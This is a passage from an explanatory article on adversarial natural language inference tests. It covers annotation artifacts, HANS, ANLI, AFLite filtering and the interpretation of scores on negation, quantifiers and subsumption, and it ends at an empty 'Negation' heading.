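# Adversarial entailment tests of logical reasoning in language models: negation, quantifiers and subsumption

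## How entailment tests work and why high scores misled

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding what one sentence implies about another. The first sentence, taken as true, is the premise, and the second is the hypothesis. Researchers have used the task since the mid-2000s to measure how well programs handle meaning, because it seems to require a grasp of word meaning, negation and quantity as well as ordinary knowledge of the world. By 2017 the best programs came within a few percentage points of human accuracy on the largest test set of the time. In 2018 several groups showed that a crude classifier could get about two thirds of that set right from the hypotheses alone. Researchers have since put much work into adversarial test sets, designing or selecting items that some model or known shortcut gets wrong. These sets often target negation ("not"), quantifiers ("most",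 "fewer than five") and subsumption, the relation between a class and its subclasses.

Most current test sets use three labels. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, explained them to their annotators with a single premise, "Two dogs are running through a field", and one hypothesis per label:

- Entailment, where the hypothesis must be true: "There are animals outdoors."
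- Neutral, where the premise leaves the hypothesis open: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradiction, where the hypothesis must be false: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025) trace the task to the Recognizing Textual Entailment challenges, which began in 2005. Early versions had only two labels, for whether or not the hypothesis followed. The three-way choice came in 2008.

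### What counts as following

A logician and an ordinary reader will not always agree on when a hypothesis "must" be true. The strict definition runs over possible situations. If w stands for a situation, P for the premise and H for the hypothesis, then:

- P entails H if, for every w in which P is true, H is true.
- P contradicts H if, for every w in which P is true, H is false.
- The pair is neutral if neither of these holds.

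*Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022), a test set for negation inside phrases, uses this definition. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025), which concerns inference about clinical trials, also uses it but counts only clinically plausible situations. This restriction lets more hypotheses pass as entailments, because each situation a researcher rules out in advance is one fewer possible counterexample.

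In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) distinguish two kinds of strict entailment. "Tom is tall and thin" entails "Tom is tall" by its form alone, so the inference still holds with any other adjectives. "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight" only if we hold the meanings of "thin" and "overweight" fixed. Inferences about subclasses also require fixed meanings, since the form of the words "dog" and "animal" doesn't show that every dog is an animal.

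Under the everyday standard, a sentence entails whatever a typical reader would conclude from it. Arkoudas and Batzoglou quote a 2006 argument by the linguist Christopher Manning, who explicitly wanted awake, careful and moderately informed people to judge the items, rather than semanticists. They call the result "entailment by democracy". It produces labels that are wrong under the strict definition. For example, most people who hear that some students managed to pass an exam conclude that some failed, although the sentence is also true if everyone passed. To illustrate entailment, AL Jallad and colleagues say that "I enjoy research work" entails "I like reading research papers", but someone can enjoy laboratory work and dislike reading papers.

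*Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) separates explicit entailments, which follow from wording and grammar, from implied ones, which also depend on something more, such as world knowledge, logical reasoning or conversational convention. It found that most existing NLI test sets contain a disproportionate share of explicit entailments.

The two large training sets that dominated the field both used an everyday sense of entailment. For the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), with 570,152 pairs, Bowman and colleagues showed about 2,500 crowd workers photo captions without the photos. For each caption, the workers wrote one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false, using "only the caption and what you know about the world". Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through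 Inference*, repeated the procedure for MultiNLI, with 433,000 pairs and premises from ten genres that range from fiction to telephone calls. The training data and the "matched" test set cover five of the genres, and the "mismatched" test set covers the other five. Williams and colleagues define an entailed hypothesis as one that is "necessarily true or appropriate" whenever the premise is true, and the words "or appropriate" loosen the definition considerably.

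The photo ties both sentences to one scene, which removes most of the ambiguity about whether they describe the same thing. Without it, the running dogs and the pets on the couch could be different animals, so the two sentences would be compatible. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence saying that a boat sank in the Pacific and another saying that a boat sank in the Atlantic. They contradict each other if there was one boat and are neutral if there were two. Assuming that every pair describes the same event does not help, because a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment would then contradict one about having a sandwich for lunch. Even with a shared scene, people disagree about labels. The gold label, which the test set counts as correct, is the majority vote of five people, and all five agreed on only about 58% of the checked pairs in each corpus.

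### Broader and narrower words

For one family of inferences, we can work out the strict answer almost mechanically. If we replace "dogs" in a sentence with the more general "animals" or the more specific "puppies", whether the new sentence follows from the old one depends on the quantifier before "dogs".

| Premise | With "animals" | With "puppies" | Position of "dogs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some dogs bark | follows | does not follow | upward monotone |
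| No dogs bark | does not follow | follows | downward monotone |
| Most dogs bark | does not follow | does not follow | non-monotone |

"Some dogs bark" entails "Some animals bark" because dogs are animals, but it doesn't entail "Some puppies bark" because the dogs that bark may all be adults. "No dogs bark" entails "No puppies bark" because puppies are dogs, but it doesn't entail "No animals bark" because seals might still bark. "Most dogs bark" is true if more than half of dogs bark. It doesn't entail "Most puppies bark" because the dogs that don't bark could include every puppy, and it doesn't entail "Most animals bark" because dogs are a small share of all animals.

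Monotonicity is a property of a position in a sentence, not the whole sentence. In "Every dog barks", "dog" is in a downward position, so "Every puppy barks" follows, and "barks" is in an upward position, so "Every dog makes a noise" also follows. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, lists negation, "few" and "without" among the other expressions that create downward positions.

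Choi also describes how readers may judge such sentences by checking whether the hypothesis describes the same situation in more general words. This habit usually gives the right answer in upward positions but can give the opposite answer elsewhere. A model could learn the same habit from SNLI or MultiNLI, where it would seldom cause errors. Choi ran an automatic tagger over 3,113 pairs from the two corpora and found no trigger for a downward or non-monotone position in 2,558 of the hypotheses (82%). The pairs come from a set on which annotators had disagreed, so the share in the full corpora may differ.

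### How a model gives its answer

Language models are first trained to predict text, which does not by itself yield one of three labels. From 2018, when Google released the pre-trained model BERT, the standard solution was fine-tuning, or further training on labelled examples of the task. The experimenter adds a small output layer, called the classification head, and feeds the premise and hypothesis into the network together. The head turns the network's internal representation of the pair into three scores, one for each label. Training on hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs adjusts the weights until the correct label tends to get the highest score. At test time, the model's answer is the label with the highest score.

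The method is still used for small models. Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, put a three-way classification head on Qwen3.5-0.8B (0.8 billion parameters) and trained it for two passes over the data. With ordinary text as input, it reached about 91.6% on SNLI. A model trained this way learns what counts as entailment from the training set, along with any other regularity that predicts the labels.

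With larger models, experimenters turned to prompting, which puts the task in the input and leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested six Llama 3.1 and Mistral base models, which have had no later training to follow instructions. It presented each pair as a multiple-choice question and counted the answer letter with the highest probability as the model's answer. Without worked examples in the prompt, accuracy was poor on nearly every test set. A single example raised it sharply, and the gains levelled off at around ten examples. A low score from a prompted model may therefore reflect an unfamiliar format as much as a failure of inference. With chat models, experimenters can also ask for the label in words and read it from the reply.

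Random guessing gives 33.3% accuracy with three labels and 50% with two, but these figures are rarely the right comparison. If one label is more common than the others, a program that always gives that label beats random guessing. Researchers call its score the majority baseline. It is about 34% on SNLI, where the labels are almost evenly balanced. When Bowman and colleagues merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into a single "not entailed" label, the baseline on the same pairs rose to 66%. A score of 70% on SNLI is therefore impressive with three labels, but with two it is only four points above the baseline.

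### Two thirds right without the premise

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, removed the premises from the two corpora and trained an off-the-shelf classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. The classifier, fastText, treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and word pairs. Accuracy should have stayed near the majority baseline, because nobody can tell whether "There are animals outdoors" follows from a premise they haven't seen.

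Working in parallel, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) applied the same idea to ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, using a recurrent neural network called InferSent instead of fastText.

| Test data | Classifier | Hypothesis only | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | fastText | 67.0% | 34.3% |
| SNLI | InferSent | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI, matched | fastText | 53.9% | 35.4% |
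| MultiNLI, matched (development set) | InferSent | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | fastText | 52.3% | 35.2% |

The hypothesis-only model of Poliak and colleagues beat the majority baseline, which always gives the most common label, on six of the ten datasets. It did no better than the baseline on the other four, so the task itself does not make labels predictable from the hypothesis alone. Its largest relative gains over the baseline were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two corpora for which people were asked to write one hypothesis for each label.

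The clues were annotation artifacts, patterns that workers left in the sentences they wrote and that predict the label without any inference. Negation was among the clearest. A worker who needs a false sentence quickly can deny something in the premise. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". Gururangan and colleagues found that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong indicators of contradiction. In Poliak and colleagues' count of SNLI, all 52 occurrences of "nobody" were in sentences labelled as contradictions, as were 84% of the occurrences of "no".

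Other clues had nothing to do with logic. "Sleeping" signalled contradiction because a sleeping person can't be doing what people in the photos usually do. "Cat" did too, probably because the photos contain so many dogs. Entailed hypotheses tended to use general words like "animal" and "outdoors", while neutral ones tended to add a purpose or a cause. Both patterns match the sample answers in the SNLI instructions, which may well have caused them. Length was also a clue, since the median neutral hypothesis had nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed ones had seven or fewer. Even the most informative words are fairly rare, so no single word accounts for much of the classifier's 67%, which came from combining many weak clues.

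Hypotheses written by language models gave away the labels more often than those written by crowd workers, at least with the models of 2023. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B essentially the same instructions that the SNLI workers had received. A BERT classifier given only the hypotheses then scored between 86% and 96% on the machine-written sets, compared with 72% on the human-written one. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, mostly to contradict the premise. Negation also gave away the label, since 94% of the occurrences of "not" in Mistral's sentences were in contradictions.

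### What a high score could mean

None of this proves that the best models of 2018 ignored the premise, but Gururangan and colleagues argued that they relied on artifacts. They split each test set into "easy" items, which fastText had classified correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" items, which it had not. They then retrained three leading pre-BERT neural networks on the full premise-hypothesis pairs. The strongest, DIIN, scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. On matched MultiNLI, it scored 87.6% on the easy items and 64.1% on the hard ones.

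The gap is large, and Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. But fastText scores zero on the hard part by construction, so DIIN's 72.7% there must come from something fastText did not use. This could be the premise or subtler clues in the hypothesis. The hard items may also be more difficult in other ways, which could explain some of the gap.

In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested the question more directly on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. The fine-tuned model scored 91% on SNLI with the premise and 70% without it. They picked 300 SNLI pairs that a simple model had labelled correctly, in most cases probably because of artifacts, and rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl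 is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts the original premise, in which a girl walks an ox through a green field, but follows from the new one, in which she rides through the Sahara. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same answer as before and be wrong nearly every time.

RoBERTa got between 76% and 90% right for five of the six kinds of label change, but only 42% for neutral pairs turned into entailments, so the artifacts still had some influence. Srikanth and Rudinger concluded that a high hypothesis-only score is a warning that a model trained on the data could ignore the premise, but doesn't establish whether it does.

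Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated this kind of check in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. They took pairs for which a model had answered something other than neutral, replaced the premise with one from a random other pair, and counted how often the answer changed. With an unrelated premise, the answer should nearly always become neutral, or "not entailed" where there are only two labels. How far models relied on the hypothesis varied mainly with the dataset. When GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had more worked examples in its prompt, its test accuracy rose but its answers became less sensitive to the premise. Accuracy alone would have suggested that the model had improved at inference.

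Cleaning the old data does not remove the ambiguity. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction containing "no" creates a new artifact, because the word then indicates that the label is not contradiction. The deleted items were also valid examples of contradiction. The problem was the mix of items, since the shortcut and the correct inference usually led to the same label in both the training and test data.

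To distinguish a learned shortcut from correct reasoning, a test needs items on which the two give different labels, such as the premise "No dogs bark" with the hypothesis "No puppies bark". A model that has learned to associate "no" with contradiction will answer "contradiction", while one that handles the downward position correctly will answer "entailment". Ordinary data contain very few such pairs. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) used a MultiNLI training split of 206,175 pairs, of which only 1,521 were entailments containing "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". On a test set with the same proportions, a model could get every such pair wrong and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy.

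## What makes a test set adversarial, and what a low score on one shows

Researchers have two main ways to find items that separate shortcuts from correct inference. Some write items to defeat a particular shortcut before running any model on them. Others keep whatever items a particular model gets wrong. Both kinds of test set are called "adversarial", but a low score means something different in each case. A model that fails items designed to defeat a shortcut has probably learned the shortcut. If researchers chose the items because the model fails them, its low score results only from that choice.

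### Templates aimed at a shortcut

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models treat shared words as a sign of entailment. They described three versions of this heuristic and built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), in which each version gives the wrong answer on half of the items that test it.

| Heuristic | A premise entails any hypothesis that is... | Item on which it fails | MultiNLI pairs for / against |
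|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made up of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 / 261 |
| Subsequence | an unbroken string of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 / 72 |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 / 58 |

The last column, from the MultiNLI training data, shows why a model might learn these heuristics (each row's counts include those in the rows below it). Pairs that fit the lexical overlap heuristic outnumber the exceptions by about eight to one, and even the exceptions may do little to correct the heuristic. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as with "I don't care" and "I care". A model could label those pairs correctly by learning a second shortcut,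 that a dropped negation means contradiction, and still use word overlap everywhere else.

For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates on which it gives the right label and five on which it gives the wrong one. One template has the premise "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" and the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]", giving pairs like "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". A program filled each template 1,000 times, for a total of 30,000 items. The vocabulary keeps both sentences plausible, so a model can't reject a hypothesis just because it describes something odd. HANS has only two labels because the distinction between neutral and contradiction was often unclear for these sentences.

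BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI along with three older models, scored 84% on MultiNLI. On HANS, all four models were nearly always right when the answer was "entailment". When it was "not entailed", they were right less than 10% of the time in most cases, where guessing would give 50%. The split by label matters because a model that guesses and a model that always answers "entailment" both score 50% on the whole set. BERT's accuracy also varied by template. It was 39% on items like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" / "The actor saw the doctor", but 0% when the hypothesis swapped subject and object.

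The models' low scores are evidence that they relied on word overlap, not just that the sentences are hard. Crowd workers averaged only 76% on a sample, though three linguists averaged 97%. But the workers did about equally well on entailed items (75%) and non-entailed items (77%), whereas someone who relied on word overlap would make nearly all their errors on the non-entailed ones. The low scores don't show that BERT was unable to tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues point to other tests in which the same pre-trained model did well on grammar that requires this distinction, and they mostly blame the MultiNLI training data, which gave the model little reason to use that ability.

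### Distorted items and contrast sets

Naik and colleagues (2018) built stress tests by changing existing items by rule. For the word-overlap test, they appended "and true is true" to MultiNLI hypotheses. This cannot change the correct label, but it lowers the share of words the premise and hypothesis have in common. For the negation test, they appended "and false is not true", which adds a "not" without changing the meaning. Other tests cover antonyms, numbers, length and spelling errors.

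Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, ran newer models on the stress tests. These are the scores on the versions made from "matched" MultiNLI items:

| Model | Negation | Word overlap | Spelling errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent (2018 result) | 48.8% | 50.0% | 58.3% |
| BERT | 64.9% | 61.6% | 78.3% |
| XLNet | 59.9% | 68.7% | 84.3% |
| RoBERTa | 62.2% | 67.4% | 86.3% |

RoBERTa scored 91% on ordinary MultiNLI and 62% on the negation test, but most of that loss may come from the strange ending, and only a little from the "not" in it. A near-identical ending without the negation lowered RoBERTa's score almost as much, and lowered BERT's more. If the collection had not included that second ending, the 62% would look like strong evidence that a stray "not" had misled RoBERTa.

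Contrast sets, which Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2020, also begin with existing items, but experts edit them by hand and the edits usually change the correct label. A small contrast set for the premise "No dogs bark" might contain:

- "No puppies bark" (entailment)
- "No animals bark" (neutral)
- "Some puppies bark" (contradiction)

A model that associates "no" with contradiction will get the first two wrong. If credit is given only when all three answers are right, a model that guesses at random succeeds about 4% of the time (one in 27), and a model that ignores the edited words never does. The method does not require an adversary model. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, consider it a promising way for experts to fill gaps and correct artifacts in tests that crowd workers wrote. They also warn that experts who write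 test data tend to favour the phenomena their field already studies.

### Writing items against a live model

For Adversarial NLI (ANLI), Nie and colleagues had crowd workers write hypotheses while a model answered them in real time. Each item went through these steps:

1. The worker receives a short passage, which serves as the premise, and a target label.
2. The worker writes a hypothesis that fits the label but might fool the model.
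3. The model's probabilities for the three labels appear on the screen. If its answer is correct, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round of collection and ten times in later ones.
4. If the model is wrong, the worker explains why it might have failed.
5. Two other people check the label. If they disagree with each other, a third decides.

Only items that the model got wrong and that passed the check could enter the development and test sets. The training set also includes items the model got right. After each round, the researchers added the new training data to the old and trained a stronger model for the next round.

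According to the passage in one item, melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons. The worker wrote the hypothesis "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", with "contradiction" as the target label. The model answered "entailment". Of the three people who checked the item, two chose "contradiction" and one chose "neutral", so the label was kept.

| Round | Adversary | Source of passages | Attempts that fooled the model and passed the check | Mean attempts per passage |
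|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | Wikipedia | 18.3% | 3.4 |
| 2 | RoBERTa (several copies) | Wikipedia | 8.1% | 6.4 |
| 3 | RoBERTa (several copies), retrained | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and others | 8.6% | 6.4 |

The round 1 adversary scored 0.0% on the round 1 test set because the set kept only items it had got wrong. In later rounds, the system picked one of several trained copies at random for each attempt, so a single copy could get some items right. The round 2 and round 3 adversaries scored 19.3% and 20.4% on their own rounds, well below the 33% expected from guessing. After training on all three rounds, RoBERTa scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4% on the round 1, 2 and 3 test sets.

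A version of RoBERTa that saw only the hypotheses scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% on ANLI's three rounds. Seeing the premise as well raised the score by less than three points in rounds 2 and 3. Nie and colleagues conclude that those rounds were too hard for the best models of the time to do better than guessing from the hypothesis. All three scores are well above chance, so ANLI also has artifacts of its own.

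*ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2022) sorts all 3,200 development items, which people wrote to fool models, by the kinds of inference a person needs to reach the label. A linguist spent several hundred hours categorizing the items, and a second expert repeated the work on 300 of them. The two agreed on 72% of decisions about broad categories and 91% about narrow ones. The linguist disputed the gold label of only 2% to 3% of items.

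Inferences about numbers fell from 40.8% of items in round 1 to 20.3% in round 3. Williams, Thrush and Kiela suggest that this was partly because the adversaries had learned to handle numbers. But most of the drop came in round 3, when the researchers brought in other kinds of text. In round 2, which used Wikipedia as round 1 had, the share was still 38.5%. Only 3.5% of the items from fiction involve numbers, compared with 39.7% of those from Wikipedia.

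Negation became much more common over the three rounds, and it was among the types that remained difficult for the best fine-tuned models of the time, even though the data contained plenty of it. We can't calculate the rate at which negation fooled the models from its growing share alone, because we would also need to know how often workers tried it and failed.

### Filtering out the easy items

Writing items by hand is slow. AFLite, an algorithm that Sakaguchi and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead takes an existing dataset and deletes the items that are easy for a chosen adversary model. The original version filters a whole dataset before anyone divides it into training and test data. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, adapted it to filter test data separately:

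1. Fine-tune the adversary on a small part of the training data. Use it to convert every other training item and every test item into a list of numbers that represents the item.
2. Divide the training items at random into two parts. Train a simple classifier on the representations in one part, then have it predict the labels of the other part and of all the test items. Repeat this many times with new random divisions.
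3. Compute a predictability score for each item, which is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of predictions.
4. Delete every test item whose score reaches a threshold. Delete the most predictable training items as well, up to a fixed number.
5. Start again from step 2 with the items that remain. Stop when too few training items reach the threshold or the training set has shrunk to a chosen size.

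If 60 out of 64 classifiers label the SNLI pair "Two dogs are running through a field" and "The pets are sitting on a couch" a contradiction, the pair's score is 0.94, and with a threshold of 0.75 the algorithm deletes it. In most of Phang and colleagues' runs, the first pass deleted more than half of the test items. The classifiers are weak, but they use the adversary's representations, so if an item survives, its gold label isn't easy to predict from those representations.

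### A test on which any model scores zero

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argues that absolute scores on test sets of a model's own errors are meaningless as measures of ability. The argument runs as follows:

1. The model makes errors on some possible inputs.
2. It is possible to collect those errors into a test set.
3. The model will score zero on that test set, however rare its errors are elsewhere.
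4. Models that are similar enough to it will also score very badly, whatever their ability.

The first premise is true of every model so far. The second is true in principle, but the effort needed to find errors varies. ANLI's workers needed almost twice as many attempts per passage in round 2 as in round 1, which is evidence that the model they were trying to fool had improved, but the test score doesn't reflect it. The third step follows by arithmetic, and it gives the same score of zero to a model that errs on one input in five and one that errs on one in a million. The fourth is a prediction about how far models share their errors, which experiments can check.

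Bowman extends the argument to people. Annotators often disagree because they read a sentence differently, so even a perfectly careful annotator will sometimes disagree with the majority label. A test set could be built from only those items, and that annotator would score 0% on it.

A little probability shows what such a test does measure. Suppose that f is the adversary, g is another model, and the test set consists of all the items in some larger pool that f gets wrong. Then:

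accuracy of g on the test = 1 − P(f and g are both wrong) / P(f is wrong)

The result depends on how many errors g shares with f. Errors that g makes on its own have no effect, because the items on which it makes them are not in the test. Here is an invented case with a pool of 100 items:

| Model | Errors in the pool | Accuracy on the pool | Accuracy on the adversarial test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 10 | 90% | 0% |
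| Model A | 5, all shared with the adversary | 95% | 50% |
| Model B | 30, none shared with the adversary | 70% | 100% |

Model A is better than the adversary at everything in the pool, and Model B is much worse than both, yet B gets the perfect score. Bowman and Dahl had raised this objection. They worry that researchers have an incentive to build models that are different from the adversary but no better, for instance by avoiding the adversary's pre-training data.

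Bowman mainly objects to how other researchers cite such results. Talmor and colleagues (2020), for example, cited ANLI for the claim that language models "do not take into account the presence of negation in sentences". ANLI can't support that claim, because its test sets leave out every negated item that the adversary model answered correctly.

### Eighteen adversaries compared

Phang and colleagues tested how much the choice of adversary matters. They filtered the validation sets of MultiNLI, SNLI and two multiple-choice tests of everyday reasoning, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, using 18 adversary models in turn. They also fine-tuned all 18 models separately on the full training data and ran each on every filtered set. The models ranged from a tiny BERT variant, which scored 60.2% on the full MultiNLI validation set, to a large DeBERTa model, which scored 90.8%.

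Stronger adversaries generally produced harder tests for all models. Nearly all models scored between 79% and 91% on MultiNLI before filtering, but no model scored above 45% after filtering with the large DeBERTa, the strongest adversary. The effect was smaller on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where most models stayed far above chance.

On MultiNLI and SNLI, filtering with strong adversaries also produced model rankings that bore little resemblance to those on the full sets and varied from one adversary to the next. This may mean that filtered tests are unreliable for comparing models. Phang and colleagues also offer the milder explanation that scores on these two datasets all fell between 35% and 45%, close enough for a few items to move a model several places. A rough calculation supports this. If 18 models are spread evenly over ten points, neighbours are about 0.6 points apart, while the sampling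 error on a test of 1,000 items is about 1.5 points. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where scores stayed further apart, stronger models still tended to rank higher, though the exact order varied.

When the adversary and the tested model started from the same pre-trained model, the tested model usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. This result is harder to attribute to noise than the previous one. The two models had been fine-tuned separately, so their shared errors must have come largely from pre-training, as expected from the fourth step of Bowman's argument.

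Filtering also left a higher share of items with disputed labels. On SNLI and MultiNLI, the stronger the adversary, the less the five annotators of each item agreed on the remaining items. Items removed in the first pass had high agreement regardless of the adversary. Some of this is expected, because an adversary that answers a mislabelled item correctly is marked wrong, so the item stays in the set. Suppose 20 of 1,000 items have the wrong gold label and the adversary answers all 20 correctly. If it also makes 80 real errors, mislabelled items make up a fifth of the remaining set. If a better adversary makes only 30 real errors, they make up two fifths.

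Phang and colleagues could not tell how many of the disputed items were mislabelled and how many were ambiguous or just difficult. ChaosNLI, a 2020 collection with 100 labels per item, suggests that much such disagreement is genuine. Either way, accuracy against a single majority label is a poor way to score these items. ANLI has less of this problem because other people checked each test item after the model got it wrong.

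A smaller experiment with ANLI gave similar results. When models were trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI, about half scored at chance on round 1, and only the largest DeBERTa models did clearly better than chance on rounds 2 and 3. RoBERTa-Large, the adversary in those two rounds, scored markedly below chance. Because they had only two adversaries to compare, Phang and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about human-written sets. They recommend testing a wide range of models and never judging a test's difficulty by the score of the adversary used to build it.

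### What the argument leaves standing

Bowman's argument doesn't apply to HANS, because McCoy and colleagues chose its templates before they knew which items BERT would miss. An imperfect model can score well on it, and the linguists got nearly everything right. The same is true of contrast sets and stress tests, as long as their makers don't select items based on a model's errors.

A low score on HANS supports the claim that, on sentences like these, the model answers as if shared words meant entailment. It doesn't estimate how often the model errs in ordinary use, because the heuristics fail on half of HANS items by design but on only about one in nine of the overlapping pairs in MultiNLI. The claim also may not hold for newer models. Bowman looked at ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed pre-trained models and found that none covered a model released after the summer of 2019,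 while five covered only BERT. Readers who compare those failures with the successes of newer models could easily misjudge what the newer models do. Bowman therefore asks anyone who reports a failure to state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a model like it.

AFLite is a less clear case because its classifiers are weaker than the full adversary, so the adversary doesn't automatically score zero. But Bowman points out that the filtering can still distort absolute scores by any amount, for reasons unrelated to the skill the test is meant to measure.

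Bowman also sets aside comparisons between models as a largely separate question. These comparisons are informative when the models are equally unlike the adversary. If one then scores 80% and the other 50%, the first is better at the items the adversary got wrong, though the scores don't show how the two compare on the rest of the task. The comparison is less reliable when one of the models shares the adversary's base model. This matters for GQNLI, for example, a quantifier test whose makers selected items against RoBERTa.

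### ANLI scores in 2026

Researchers still use ANLI. In September 2026, Boufouss and colleagues used it to test whether a model can work from a graph of the facts in a sentence instead of the text. Replacing the text with the graph lowered scores by 1.9 points on SNLI and by 9 to 14 points on ANLI.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) reports results from November 2026 for eight large language models, with fine-tuned RoBERTa models as a reference. The ANLI figures below are averages over the three rounds.

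| Model | ANLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.2% | 88.9% |
| GPT-4o | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 63.6% | 80.7% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 61.6% | 89.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.7% | 74.2% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 56.1% | 87.8% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 55.6% | 67.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 51.4% | 88.8% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's small lead over the 2020 RoBERTa model in the ANLI column is not a reliable measure of how much better it is at inference. RoBERTa had the advantage of training on about 163,000 ANLI items, while the large language models received only a short instruction. But RoBERTa was also the adversary in two of the three rounds, which put it at a disadvantage. Nobody has measured the relative size of these two effects here.

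The scores also depend on the test conditions. Only Grok 4.7 reasoned before it answered, and its scores come from 400 items per task. The others had to choose a label directly and were tested with a single prompt wording. Some also tended to favour one label. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, gave the same label to 52% of MultiNLI items, though the labels are nearly balanced. The comparison left out the strongest models of late 2026, so these figures don't establish how well current AI can do on ANLI.

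The study also illustrates Bowman's point. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis created 148 new items, written by two language models told to avoid the best-known clues in the hypothesis, such as negation in contradictions. All eight models scored between 93% and 98% on them. The items were easy, partly because the researchers kept only those whose human labels matched the intended ones. But the same models, which scored 51% to 78% on ANLI, could clearly draw many inferences without the usual clues. The way ANLI's makers selected its items contributed a lot to the models' lower scores on it.

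ANLI seems to contain fewer clues than MultiNLI. When the researchers deleted all the nouns, which should make most items unanswerable, the models that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance accuracy on MultiNLI and 14% to 29% on ANLI. A simple classifier that saw only the hypotheses reached 54.3% accuracy on MultiNLI and 42% to 43% on ANLI. Writing items to fool a model evidently removed many of the easy clues, but not all.

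### Fixed tests or new rounds

Bowman and Dahl also object that selecting items by a model's errors can remove whole skills from the test. If that model handles simple negation perfectly, the filtered test will contain no simple negation, and a later model that gets it wrong will lose no points. A test made this way may be hard and still fail to cover the task. For a broad measure of language understanding, they would prefer ordinary tests with better coverage, more reliable labels and enough items to detect small differences, along with separate measures of social bias.

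Testing becomes more expensive as models approach perfect scores, because most items no longer distinguish between the models. Bowman and Dahl calculate that detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many items as detecting one from 80% to 81%. They estimate that 500,000 inference items with ten labels each would cost over a million dollars, even on optimistic assumptions. Adversarial collection avoids much of this cost by concentrating on items that are still difficult for models.

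Nie and colleagues saw this as a reason to keep collecting items. Any fixed test eventually becomes too easy, but people who write new items against the latest model can target its current weaknesses. When ANLI is no longer difficult, researchers can collect another round. Dynabench, a platform that Kiela and colleagues described in 2021, made this a continuing process. In the ANLI experiments, adding each round to the training data did little or no harm to accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI.

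The drawback is that scores from different rounds are not directly comparable. RoBERTa scored 19.3% on round 2, for which it was the adversary, and the improved version scored 20.4% on round 3. Those two scores alone don't show that the model had improved. The collection records are more useful because they show that, on Wikipedia passages, the share of attempts that produced a verified error fell from 18.3% in round 1 to 8.1% in round 2 and 6.9% in round 3.

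Bowman and Dahl suggest adversarial competitions in which people would try to fool several systems, with the aim of comparing how hard it is to find valid errors in each. A conventional test would track progress between competitions. To learn about negation or quantifiers in particular, the organisers would also have to sort the failed attempts by type, which the ANLI annotation did only for the successful ones.

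## Negation

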